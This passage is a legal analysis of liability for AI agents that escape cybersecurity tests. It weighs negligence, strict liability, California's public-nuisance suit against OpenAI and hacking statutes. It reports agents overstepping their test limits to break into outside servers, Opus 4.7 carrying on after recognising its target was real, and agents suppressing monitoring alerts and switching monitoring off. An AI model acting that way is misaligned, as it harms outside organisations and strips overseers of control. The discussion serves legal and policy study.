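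Courts could interpret "distribution" broadly enough to cover internal use. Ramakrishnan warns that this would bring in other product liability rules, such as liability for everyone in the supply chain, and might expose hobbyists who share a free model to liability. Irregular's position may be different because it supplied faulty test environments commercially. A victim could argue that these were defective products, but a court might well treat building a custom test as a service.

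### Two proposals for changing negligence law

Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability for AI development. He would keep negligence as the main basis of liability and fix what he sees as two gaps in it. The first is that, under present rules, a developer who carelessly lets a model get loose owes nothing to the people it defrauds, because their loss is purely economic. He compares this to a famous stock trader who carelessly lets a parrot escape. If somebody loses money by acting on the parrot's remarks about the market, the trader owes that person nothing, for the same reason.

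His solution is a wider duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. For a break-in, a court would borrow its definition of the wrong from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the victim could then claim the cost of responding to the intrusion. The developer would still escape liability if it had been careful. He gives four main reasons:

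- Several developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating because of those promises.
- Courts have created new duties before, for example to protect privacy, when existing law fell too far behind what most people thought was right.
- Courts are readier to compensate financial loss when one side depends heavily on the other's care.
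- The developer made the agent, so it is more closely tied to the agent's behaviour than an employer is to an employee's.

The last reason has some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who defrauded them, over a dissenting objection that the loss was purely economic.

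Ramakrishnan's wording suits released models better than internal tests, in which the developer releases nothing. This seems a minor problem, since most of his reasons apply equally to a model that gets out by accident. The comparison with human wrongdoers is a bigger problem, because crimes usually depend on what the person believed. A human security tester who had been told that a target was imaginary would probably not be guilty of hacking it. The duty would therefore apply less easily to runs in which the model was honestly mistaken than to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 runs, in which the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. The victim's loss could be the same in either case, so courts would do better to ask only whether the owner had permitted the access.

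A court would also have to avoid allowing the endless claims that the gas leak decision was meant to prevent. It could do this by limiting the new duty to organisations whose systems an agent entered. That would protect Hugging Face and the owner of the little-known website, but not companies that only lost business as a result. With this limit, the case for the wider duty seems strong. Judges might still prefer to leave the change to legislatures, since courts in California and England have both recently defended the present rule.

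The second proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. Courts already let a jury infer negligence from some accidents, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the victim doesn't have to show what the warehouse's workers did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury make the same inference when a model has clearly malfunctioned, without expert evidence or other proof of the developer's mistake. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it could show that it had been careful. A court could recognise a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would be unlawful in a human, violated clear public expectations of safety, or went against what the developer itself intended.

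His main reason is that having to prove carelessness adds cost and uncertainty to a lawsuit, even for someone who would probably win. This lowers the settlement an injured person can expect and may stop some people from suing. He adds that the rule would help make up for how much more developers know than anyone who might sue them. Many outside experts used to work for developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. An injured website owner could therefore struggle to find a qualified witness willing to testify.

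In a cybersecurity test, the developer has told the model to attack something, so an attack isn't a malfunction unless the target is a stranger. If the model reaches a stranger through a connection that should not have existed, it is reasonable to infer carelessness, because supposedly closed tests don't usually have open connections unless somebody has made a mistake. The inference is less reasonable if the model escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about, since this could happen to a careful developer. Letting the jury infer negligence in that case would come close to imposing strict liability.

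Ramakrishnan accepts that his proposal moves negligence in that direction, and that it has a drawback. Claimants who must prove carelessness search a company's records and often make public what they find. If they can win without that search, the public may learn less. He answers that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. He also expects claimants to keep investigating, because evidence of serious misconduct can increase their damages. The early chatbot lawsuits support this expectation, since several make detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

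Liability can discourage developers from looking for harm, and neither proposal deals with this. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them. A company that expected every discovery to bring a lawsuit would have a reason to search less thoroughly. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can't solve this. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that harm someone and fail to make reasonable efforts to discover and disclose the harm. He doubts, though, that any change to liability would be enough without regulation in advance. Extra damages would deter a developer only if it thought somebody else might discover the harm.

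## Whether risky AI tests should carry strict liability

A developer that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing in negligence, even if its model breaks into a stranger's computers and the stranger must pay for the clean-up. Strict liability would make the developer pay. Courts already impose it on a few activities, such as blasting and keeping tigers, that remain dangerous however careful people are. American law calls these abnormally dangerous activities. No court seems to have decided yet whether testing an AI model can be one of them.

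### From a flooded mine to a burst pipe

John Rylands owned a cotton mill in Lancashire, and his contractors dug a reservoir to supply it. They found five blocked mineshafts in the reservoir's bed. Nobody realised that the blockages were weak or that the shafts connected with Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring colliery. Water burst into the colliery in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher closed it and sued.

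Fletcher won in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 1868, although Rylands had known nothing about the connection. The rule came from Colin Blackburn, a judge in the court below, who held that anyone who brings onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at their own risk. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), which applies the case to the Hugging Face break-in, suggests that the judges were influenced by two recent reservoir bursts that had killed more than 300 people.

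Blackburn's words describe an escaped AI agent rather well, but English courts have since narrowed his rule. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery's solvent seeped into the ground and contaminated a borehole that supplied drinking water. The tannery was not liable, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm when the spills happened. A claimant must show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. This is now easy to show when a model under test breaks into someone else's systems, even if it got out through a flaw that nobody knew about.

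The second limit comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). A water pipe supplying 66 council flats failed, though nobody had been careless, and the water washed away an embankment supporting a high-pressure gas main. The gas company made the main safe and sued the council for the cost. It lost because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land, and the rule covers only unusual uses that are exceptionally dangerous if something escapes.

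Australia's highest court had merged the rule into negligence in 1994. The Lords refused to do the same, but Lord Bingham observed that few if any English claimants had won on this rule alone in the previous 60 years. The rule also protects only interests in land, so it offers little to an organisation whose data an agent has copied.

### The American tests

Most American states accepted some version of the *Rylands* rule. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1977, gives courts six factors to weigh together, and California's courts have generally used them. The Restatement (Third) replaced the list in 2010 with two conditions. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the text of the new section 20, under which an activity is abnormally dangerous if:

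1. it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
2. it is not in common usage.

The same document gives the example of a farmer who burns off straw after the harvest. Even with every reasonable precaution, such fires spread to a neighbour's land about one time in ten and usually do a lot of damage. A neighbour whose property burns would not have to show that the farmer did anything wrong.

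### Why courts ask whether care would have been enough

The best-known American case on the subject began with a leaking railway tank car near Chicago. In *Memorandum and Order*, the trial judge, Moran, recorded that between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, spilled in a freight yard and that about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily. The yard's owner, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, spent almost $1 million on the clean-up and sued the manufacturer, American Cyanamid. Moran held Cyanamid strictly liable in 1987, partly because so many people lived near the yard.

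An appeals court reversed the decision in 1990. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that acrylonitrile doesn't leak from a sound tank car, and that this one leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it. Negligence law, he argued, already gives companies a good reason to do both. Strict liability adds something only when care isn't enough, because it then encourages people to move, change or reduce the activity. Rerouting chemicals around cities would have lengthened journeys and perhaps not reduced accidents. Posner also noted that 52 of the chemicals that railways carried in bulk ranked as more hazardous than acrylonitrile, so a ruling against Cyanamid would have applied to much of the industry.

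*Indiana Harbor* has been very influential, which some scholars regret. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) calls Posner's reasoning deeply flawed and blames it for courts' reluctance to treat anything as abnormally dangerous. Sykes (2007) accepts the result but doubts that the Restatement's factors make economic sense. Posner's argument seems weakest when a victim can tell that somebody was careless but not who. Several companies had handled the tank car, and a developer and a testing firm may similarly share responsibility for an open internet connection.

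### An internal test with safeguards removed

Under the older Restatement, an internal test gives a mixed result, and a released model is a clearly worse fit.

| Factor in section 520 | Internal test with safeguards removed | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Yes for break-ins; unproven for injury or physical damage | Low for most uses |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Modest in 2026, but grave if an agent disabled a hospital | Similar worst cases, often through a user's misuse |
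| Inability of reasonable care to remove the risk | No if someone left a connection open; perhaps if the model finds unknown flaws | Safeguards remove much of the risk but not all |
| Activity not in common usage | Favours strict liability | Weighs against it |
| Unsuitable place | Hard to apply, unless a connected machine counts as one | Hard to apply |
| Danger greater than value to the community | Disputed | Usually weighs against strict liability |

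The 2026 incidents differ in whether reasonable care could have prevented them. Anthropic's models reached strangers through connections that somebody should have checked, so under Posner's reasoning those escapes are a matter for negligence law, like the badly maintained tank car. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw, which is closer to the straw fire, although OpenAI had also resumed testing after several warnings.

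A developer's defence against strict liability can therefore support a negligence claim, and vice versa. If it argues that proper containment would have held the model, it weakens the case for strict liability but suggests that its own containment was careless. If it argues that no reasonable precaution could have stopped the model, it has a good answer to negligence but concedes much of the first condition for strict liability. A claimant can bring both claims in one lawsuit.

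Good containment could make the risk ordinary. If a developer can run a test on machines with no physical connection to any network, reasonable care leaves very little danger, and the first condition isn't met. But some tests need a connection, and a model that is good at finding flaws may find one in the barriers around it. The remaining risk could therefore grow as models improve, unless containment improves at least as fast. Nobody has measured that risk yet, because the 2026 escapes came from programmes that had left out fairly obvious precautions. Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500 partly reflects those mistakes, so it can't show how often a careful developer's models would escape. The rate is far below the farmer's one in ten, but a court would also have to consider the number of runs and how bad the worst escape could be.

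A bigger obstacle is that Section 20 makes a defendant strictly liable only for physical harm. The older Restatement covers harm to people, land and goods, and limits liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Suppose a court decided that cyber tests are abnormally dangerous because an agent might shut down a hospital. A patient's family could use that ruling, but a company that had lost only the secrecy of its files could not. Hugging Face would again have to argue that servers it can no longer trust count as damaged property.

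Courts have extended strict liability before. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, contractors digging a tunnel had wrecked a Brooklyn garage by setting off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet away. Since 1893, New York had held blasters liable without proof of carelessness only if they threw rocks or other debris onto somebody's property. The state's highest court dropped that requirement because a shock wave can do as much damage as a rock. Someone harmed by a digital intrusion could argue that courts should now extend the rule to damaged data. But the damage in *Spano* was physical, so that would be a much larger step.

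It is easier to show that these tests are not in common usage. Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. Telling such a model to attack targets with its safeguards off is even less common. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would weaken the argument. If thousands of security firms ran similar tests every day, a court might well treat the tests as common.

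### A released model

The first condition concerns the danger that remains when everyone, including users, takes reasonable care. Much of the danger from a released model comes from people who misuse it, so a court could say that the model would be reasonably safe if used carefully. American courts generally don't hold gun sellers strictly liable for what criminals do with the guns, on the similar reasoning that the danger lies in the improper use and not in the sale.

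Courts also distinguish activities from products. vLex's *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016) describes a 2005 decision in which a federal court in Nebraska followed *Indiana Harbor* and held that this kind of strict liability depends on what a company does, not on what it makes. A developer that sells access to a model looks more like a manufacturer, while one that runs its own agent with instructions to break into computers is carrying out the activity itself.

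Common usage also counts against strict liability for released models. The comments to the Restatement (Third) treat electricity supply as common even though a single company may run all the wires, because nearly every building is connected to them. AI products that people use at work and at home are becoming common in the same sense, even if only a few companies can train the models behind them.

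### The case for strict liability

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. He argues that developers themselves describe a technology that is rapidly getting better at breaking into computers and whose safeguards will always be imperfect. If nobody can fully remove the danger to other people's systems, he argues, the law should treat the technology like blasting. Juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what a careful developer would have done, and companies that had to pay for the damage would have a stronger reason to invest in safeguards.

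Porcaro admits that the doctrine traditionally deals with physical harm. He thinks courts could extend it, especially when a cyberattack has physical effects, and that state legislatures could adopt it for AI directly. He shows that some risk remains, as it does with every activity, but the Restatement requires a highly significant risk that remains even after reasonable care. The OpenAI test is imperfect evidence of such a risk because OpenAI may not have taken reasonable care.

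In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), Renee Henson compares AI to nuclear power because the creators of both admitted that they didn't fully understand how much harm the technology could do. She argues that this makes negligence a poor fit, since a claimant may be unable to show what a careful developer should have foreseen. She would keep most of the six factors for strict liability but drop common usage and the suitability of the place. Both changes make sense for AI, because how many people do something has little to do with how dangerous it is, and an agent on the internet doesn't act in a single place whose suitability a court could judge.

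Henson's emphasis on unpredictability could undermine her argument, because the Restatement (Third) requires a foreseeable risk. The distinction from *Cambridge Water* helps here, since a developer may be able to foresee that an agent could break into somebody's computers, but not how. But even Henson limits her proposal to injuries to people, land or personal property, so it would not clearly cover the organisations whose data the models reached in 2026.

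Weil has made the most sustained case for strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI to dynamite and to a neighbour's pet tiger, whose owner would have to pay if it bit off someone's hand, however strong the cage was. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he argued that training and deploying advanced models exposes outsiders to risks for which nobody compensates them. He acknowledges that applying the doctrine to AI would extend it significantly, and he expects the dispute to be about whether a highly significant danger remains after reasonable care.

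More recently, Weil has argued that negligence law can't deal with some AI accidents at all. To win, a victim must identify a precaution the defendant failed to take. If a model does something harmful that current science can't predict or prevent, there is no such precaution to identify, so the victim loses.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat going ahead with a risky test as the careless act. He cites a British judge who said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. He also found no developer that had defended itself by saying its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say they took reasonable precautions, probably because the other defence would horrify a jury.

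Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law can hold a developer liable for a reckless decision to run a test, but it doesn't cover a reasonable one. If a test is valuable enough to justify its remaining risk, running it isn't careless, and an outsider harmed by it gets no compensation. Weil's argument is therefore strongest for useful tests run by careful developers.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. He thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

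### Which objections apply to internal tests

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a company under strict liability pays for all the harm it causes but isn't paid for all the good it does. He imagines a model so good at teaching programming that one student learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it might make the model less helpful to everyone else. Similarly, a developer that had to pay for every wrong diagnosis might stop its chatbot from discussing symptoms, even if the chatbot prevented many more deaths than it caused.

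The law makes a similar allowance for farm animals. In 2015 a court in Washington state refused to hold a ram's owner strictly liable after the ram attacked the owner's friend, partly because the temperament that makes a ram dangerous also makes it useful for breeding. Owners must still take more care with a ram than with a ewe.

The examples of the programming student and the diagnosis don't carry over to an internal test, because no member of the public is using the model. Strict liability for tests would also give a developer much less reason to make its released products less helpful than strict liability for those products would. The developer can study a dangerous ability in isolation, just as a farmer can keep a ram behind a good fence. But the objection still applies to the decision to test at all, because much of a safety test's value goes to the public. A developer that had to pay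 for all the harm its tests caused might run too few of them, or release models after less testing.

Defenders of strict liability answer that governments should subsidise useful activities separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that this could work for released models, since a subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular users. Safety tests are much easier to subsidise because each is a project with a budget and a written purpose. Britain already pays for some through the AI Security Institute.

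Another objection is that nobody can draw a clear line around dangerous abilities. An agent that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous. Ramakrishnan asks what courts should do about a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. He thinks courts could decide only by weighing risks and benefits, as they already do under negligence law.

A rule for internal tests could avoid some of this if it were based on what the developer does. A court or legislature could ask whether the developer had removed the safeguards used in its released products, and whether it had told an agent to break into computers. Developers usually record both. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as an agent that does ordinary research inside the company and starts using other people's credentials. Developers might also leave one weak filter in place to avoid the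 rule. These problems are more manageable than classifying everything that a general-purpose model can do.

Ramakrishnan's point about lost information applies fully to internal tests. Strict liability, like his own malfunction rule, would give claimants less reason to search a company's records. He cites studies finding that bad publicity from a lawsuit deters companies more than damages do. The loss of information could be greater for internal tests than for released products, because the public never sees the tests and has few other ways to learn about them. This objection still doesn't seem decisive, since a regulator could require the same information without making the victim pay to uncover it.

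### Whether English law already covers the gap

The UK Human Rights Blog accepts that an agent that escapes and conspires with other agents fits Blackburn's description, and that victims may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. It still expects English courts to leave the law unchanged. Most of the reported incidents could support a claim in negligence, and each escape makes the next one more foreseeable.

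English claimants might also use trespass to goods, a claim for direct interference with someone's belongings. In 2026 the High Court found Saudi Arabia liable for it after it infected a critic's phones with spyware. The blog concedes that no case yet involves someone who got into a database by accident. Saudi Arabia had acted deliberately, whereas the developers in the 2026 incidents didn't know what their models were doing.

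This view is persuasive about the incidents so far, because most involved mistakes that a careful company could have avoided, but less so about future ones. The blog itself suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw in its own software was not reasonably evident, and compares the flaw to the old mine workings under Rylands' reservoir. Fletcher won only because the judges didn't require him to prove fault. If a court required at least carelessness for trespass too, someone whose servers an agent had entered through an unknown flaw would have no claim.

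### How much testing to do

Even if negligence law made every developer careful, it would do little to limit how many tests they run. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2018) uses this point to argue that American law is wrong to exclude common activities from strict liability. He finds that the United States is the only country with this exclusion, although the English test of ordinary use seems to exclude many of the same activities.

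Suppose a truck driver takes a long route to the shops because the view is nicer. The driver is careful the whole way but endangers more pedestrians than they would on the short route. Hardly any court would call the choice of route negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any harm they caused, so they would take the long route only if the view was worth more to them than the extra danger.

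Strict liability doesn't necessarily make companies more careful than negligence does. Under either rule, a sensible company buys a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence it does this to avoid being at fault, and under strict liability to reduce the damages it owes. The rules differ in who bears the harm that these precautions don't prevent. Under negligence, outsiders bear it, so the company has no financial reason to consider that harm when deciding how much testing to do.

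Suppose an AI test programme leaves outsiders with $1.7 million of expected harm even after all reasonable precautions, and is worth $1 million to the developer after it has paid for those precautions. Under negligence the developer owes nothing for the harm, so it goes ahead and keeps the $1 million. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, so it expects to lose $700,000 and cancels the programme. Which decision is better depends on how much the programme would benefit everyone else.

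| | External benefit of $0.2 million | External benefit of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Net effect on society | Loss of $0.5 million | Gain of $4.3 million |
| Result under negligence | The programme wrongly goes ahead | The programme rightly goes ahead |
| Result under strict liability | The programme rightly stops | The programme wrongly stops |

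The dividing line is an external benefit of $0.7 million. A test that only helps a developer sell a coding product probably has a smaller external benefit than that, while one that shows hospitals how to block a new kind of attack could easily have a much larger one. Developers have a strong incentive to describe their tests as the second kind.

Ramakrishnan could reply that a negligence rule can give the right result in both cases. If the external benefit is only $0.2 million, the programme does more harm than good, and a court could hold that running it at all was careless. This works in principle, but the court would have to estimate what a test was worth to society, using evidence that mostly comes from the developer, and judges usually avoid such questions even in cases about driving.

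Strict liability combined with a subsidy also leads the developer to the right decision in both cases. If the test is worth $5 million to the public, a grant of a little over $0.7 million would persuade the developer to run it, and the developer would still pay anyone its model harmed. The grant-maker would have to estimate the external benefit too, but it could do so before the test, consult other experts, and refuse to pay if it was unconvinced. This arrangement seems fairer to the outsiders, who would otherwise pay for a public benefit because an agent happened to choose their computers.

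A developer can run only part of a programme. Suppose the first half of the runs is worth $0.9 million to the developer and the second half only $0.1 million, because most of the learning comes early. Each half leaves $0.85 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would run the first half and drop the second, whereas a negligence rule would give it no reason to stop halfway.

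The calculation assumes that the developer would pay the full $1.7 million. If half of the harm fell on organisations that never discovered who had entered their systems, the developer would expect to pay only $0.85 million and would run the whole programme regardless of the external benefit. The requirement of physical harm would reduce the expected payment much further, because most of the damage would probably be to data and staff time. The abnormally dangerous activity doctrine as it stands would therefore have little effect on how many tests developers run.

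Changing that would probably take legislation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a law making developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the known 2026 incidents came close to it. A high threshold protects developers from constant lawsuits but leaves out the ordinary victims of a test. Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability works worst for catastrophes, since a company that would go bankrupt either way gains little by making a disaster smaller.

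A narrower law would suit internal tests better. It could require a developer to pay for investigating and repairing any intrusion by a model it was testing without the usual safeguards, even if the developer had been careful. The law would have to cover these costs expressly, even where there was no physical damage. It could exclude lost business, for the reasons courts give in negligence cases, and leave released models under the existing rules. The main argument against such a law is that it would make some useful safety tests unprofitable, so a legislature that adopted it should also be prepared to fund those tests.

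## Who can act when the victim does not sue

Negligence and strict liability both depend on the victim going to court. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in the summer that the company would take no legal action for the time being, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports that he instead asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the models did and a large commitment of computing power for building defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* puts the price of that computing power at $100mn.

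A company in this position has reasons not to sue even if its claim is good. It may not recover its clean-up costs, and OpenAI's lawyers would go through its security failings in public. Hugging Face also has to consider its new owner, Nvidia, which sells OpenAI huge numbers of chips. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) reports the $13 billion sale. Delangue could still change his mind, since most of the possible claims have time limits of at least two years.

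Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the break-ins, and victims cannot sue over a break-in they do not know about. If only victims can enforce a developer's duty, it may go unenforced even when it is clear. Since August, state attorneys general, campaign groups and the European Commission have all tried to act without the victims.

### California's case against OpenAI

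On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws, and Hugging Face doesn't have to take part under either of them. One is the law on public nuisance. The other is the Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and forbids three kinds of business practice:

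- **Unlawful** practices break some other law, which the claimant can then enforce through section 17200.
- **Unfair** practices are harder to define. Some California courts weigh the harm against the benefits, while others look for a conflict with a policy that a specific law already expresses.
- **Fraudulent** practices are likely to deceive the public, whether or not anybody can prove having relied on them.

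Claimants have stretched these categories a long way. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI, by offering ChatGPT, in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence.

Since 2004, private claimants under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California attorney general can ask a court to stop the practice and impose civil penalties for each violation without showing such a loss. His office invoked these powers in *People v. Hyundai*.

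The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, deliberately left out or removed protections during tests, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before July that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by assuring it that these tests were run under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened.

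According to a new allegation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those incidents may never have left the company's computers or harmed outsiders, since agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, even a state with legal powers to demand documents has learned little that wasn't already public.

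OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it cites the technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". There seems to have been no ruling or further filing by early December, so the state's claims remain allegations. However, many of the basic facts come from OpenAI's own reports, and the parties will probably argue more about what OpenAI knew and had promised than about what the agents did.

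OpenAI is right that other laboratories have had escapes, but a company can't usually defend itself by pointing out that the state hasn't sued its competitors.

### What the state could win

Bonta wants an injunction, restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley reports. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

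The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If each misleading statement to each customer counted, the total could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for the misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The penalties were that large mainly because there had been so many brochures and other communications. The state therefore stands to collect more for what OpenAI told the public than for what its agents did to outsiders.

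Restitution also favors customers over outsiders. Under section 17200, it normally means returning money that the defendant obtained from someone. The break-in cost Hugging Face money, but OpenAI didn't receive any of it. A ChatGPT subscriber who paid because of a false safety promise might get a refund, while the owner of a hacked server got nothing. Any profits from a research test would be hard to calculate.

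An injunction is worth more to outsiders than any of these payments, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its tests. When parents suing OpenAI over ChatGPT asked a court to order age verification, Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* objected that such an order amounts to public policy. The same objection applies here, because a judge would be writing technical rules for one developer, on evidence chosen by two opposing sides, and the rules wouldn't bind Anthropic or Meta. But no legislature had written detailed rules for these tests by July, and a judge can at least hear evidence about the particular failures. An order that OpenAI check its containment and stop a test when agents get out would also be much less like legislation than an order about which models it may build.

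### Is a risk to everyone online a public nuisance?

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares. The usual examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. Section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which Bonta cites, allows a public body or officer with legal authority to have a public nuisance removed, or "abated". Earlier sections define a nuisance to include anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and make it public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state's supreme court held in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997) that the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable.

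Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He should be able to show that enough people are affected, since section 3480 allows the effect on each of them to be unequal. The lack of widespread damage needn't defeat his case either. In *R v Lister* (1857), English judges held that the danger to neighbours was enough to uphold the conviction of merchants who had stored large amounts of naphtha, a highly flammable liquid, in a crowded part of London.

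The shared right is much harder to identify. The agents entered particular servers, whose owners each have a private right to keep strangers out, but didn't obstruct the internet for the public. Courts in several states have refused to treat a collection of private rights as a public right. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court doubted that the public has a right to be free from the danger that some people will misuse guns. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the drugs had harmed individual patients rather than a shared resource.

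California's courts have been more generous. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Although the homes were private, the court decided that the community has a shared interest in housing that doesn't poison children. If that is a public right, a court could also recognise a public right to use computer networks without attacks from developers' test agents. The court also emphasised what the companies knew, which would help a case based on warnings that OpenAI had received.

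The state would have a better case if it concentrated on resources that many people share, such as public software registries and widely used collections of models, because tampering with one of those could harm thousands of users. But Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, so the case would be about what nearly happened. OpenAI could also reply that each person's chance of harm was too small to be a substantial interference. A cyber test poses a very small danger to each of several billion people, whereas naphtha stored next door seriously endangers a few dozen.

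Abatement is also meant for a continuing problem, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards. According to the Associated Press, Bonta responds that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

The nuisance claim is plausible in California but would probably fail in many other states. It also needs a limit, because companies that sell insecure software and universities that neglect their servers expose everyone online to some danger too, and hardly anyone would want a judge to treat them as public nuisances. The court could limit the claim to developers that tell a model to attack computers, remove its safeguards and know that their containment has already failed. That limit would cover OpenAI after 5 July but probably not Anthropic, which believed its test environments were closed.

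### Why laws against hacking fit badly

Federal prosecutors, as well as victims, can enforce the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it depends on what a person intended or knew. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point out that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. They set out the provisions that matter here, which cover anyone who:

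1. intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information;
2. knowingly transmits code and so intentionally causes damage; or
3. intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage.

The three lawyers think the last of these provisions gives prosecutors and victims a plausible case. A developer that runs a highly capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet is arguably disregarding a known risk. But under that provision, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI and Anthropic meant their models to attack test targets.

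The cited cases don't close this gap, because in each one a person had deliberately reached the computers in question. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. He hadn't meant to cause so much damage, but he had written the program to get into machines he had no right to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court let a driver sue over a remote software update that Porsche had chosen to send to customers' cars and that allegedly caused damage.

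A court might be able to attribute the model's own purpose to the company. Gabriel Weil observes, in an article that eNCA quotes, that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had committed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real before continuing, which would look very much like intent in a human. But Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the same reporter that courts probably aren't ready to find intent in anything that isn't human. Ryan Calo expects a criminal case to fail unless the people responsible were substantially certain that a crime would occur and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's warnings by 7 July were serious, but they probably didn't amount to near-certainty that the next test would break into another company.

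British law has the same weakness. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised.

In June 2026, President Trump told federal prosecutors in Executive Order 14409 to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, including the use of AI agents to access data unlawfully. Such an order can get cases prosecuted sooner, but prosecutors must still prove intent.

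Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because such a record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But a record showing that managers knew their containment leaked and approved the test anyway would be strong evidence for the prosecution. After a few such cases, developers' lawyers may be less willing to recommend keeping these records, but developers should still keep them.

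### What California's AB 316 changes

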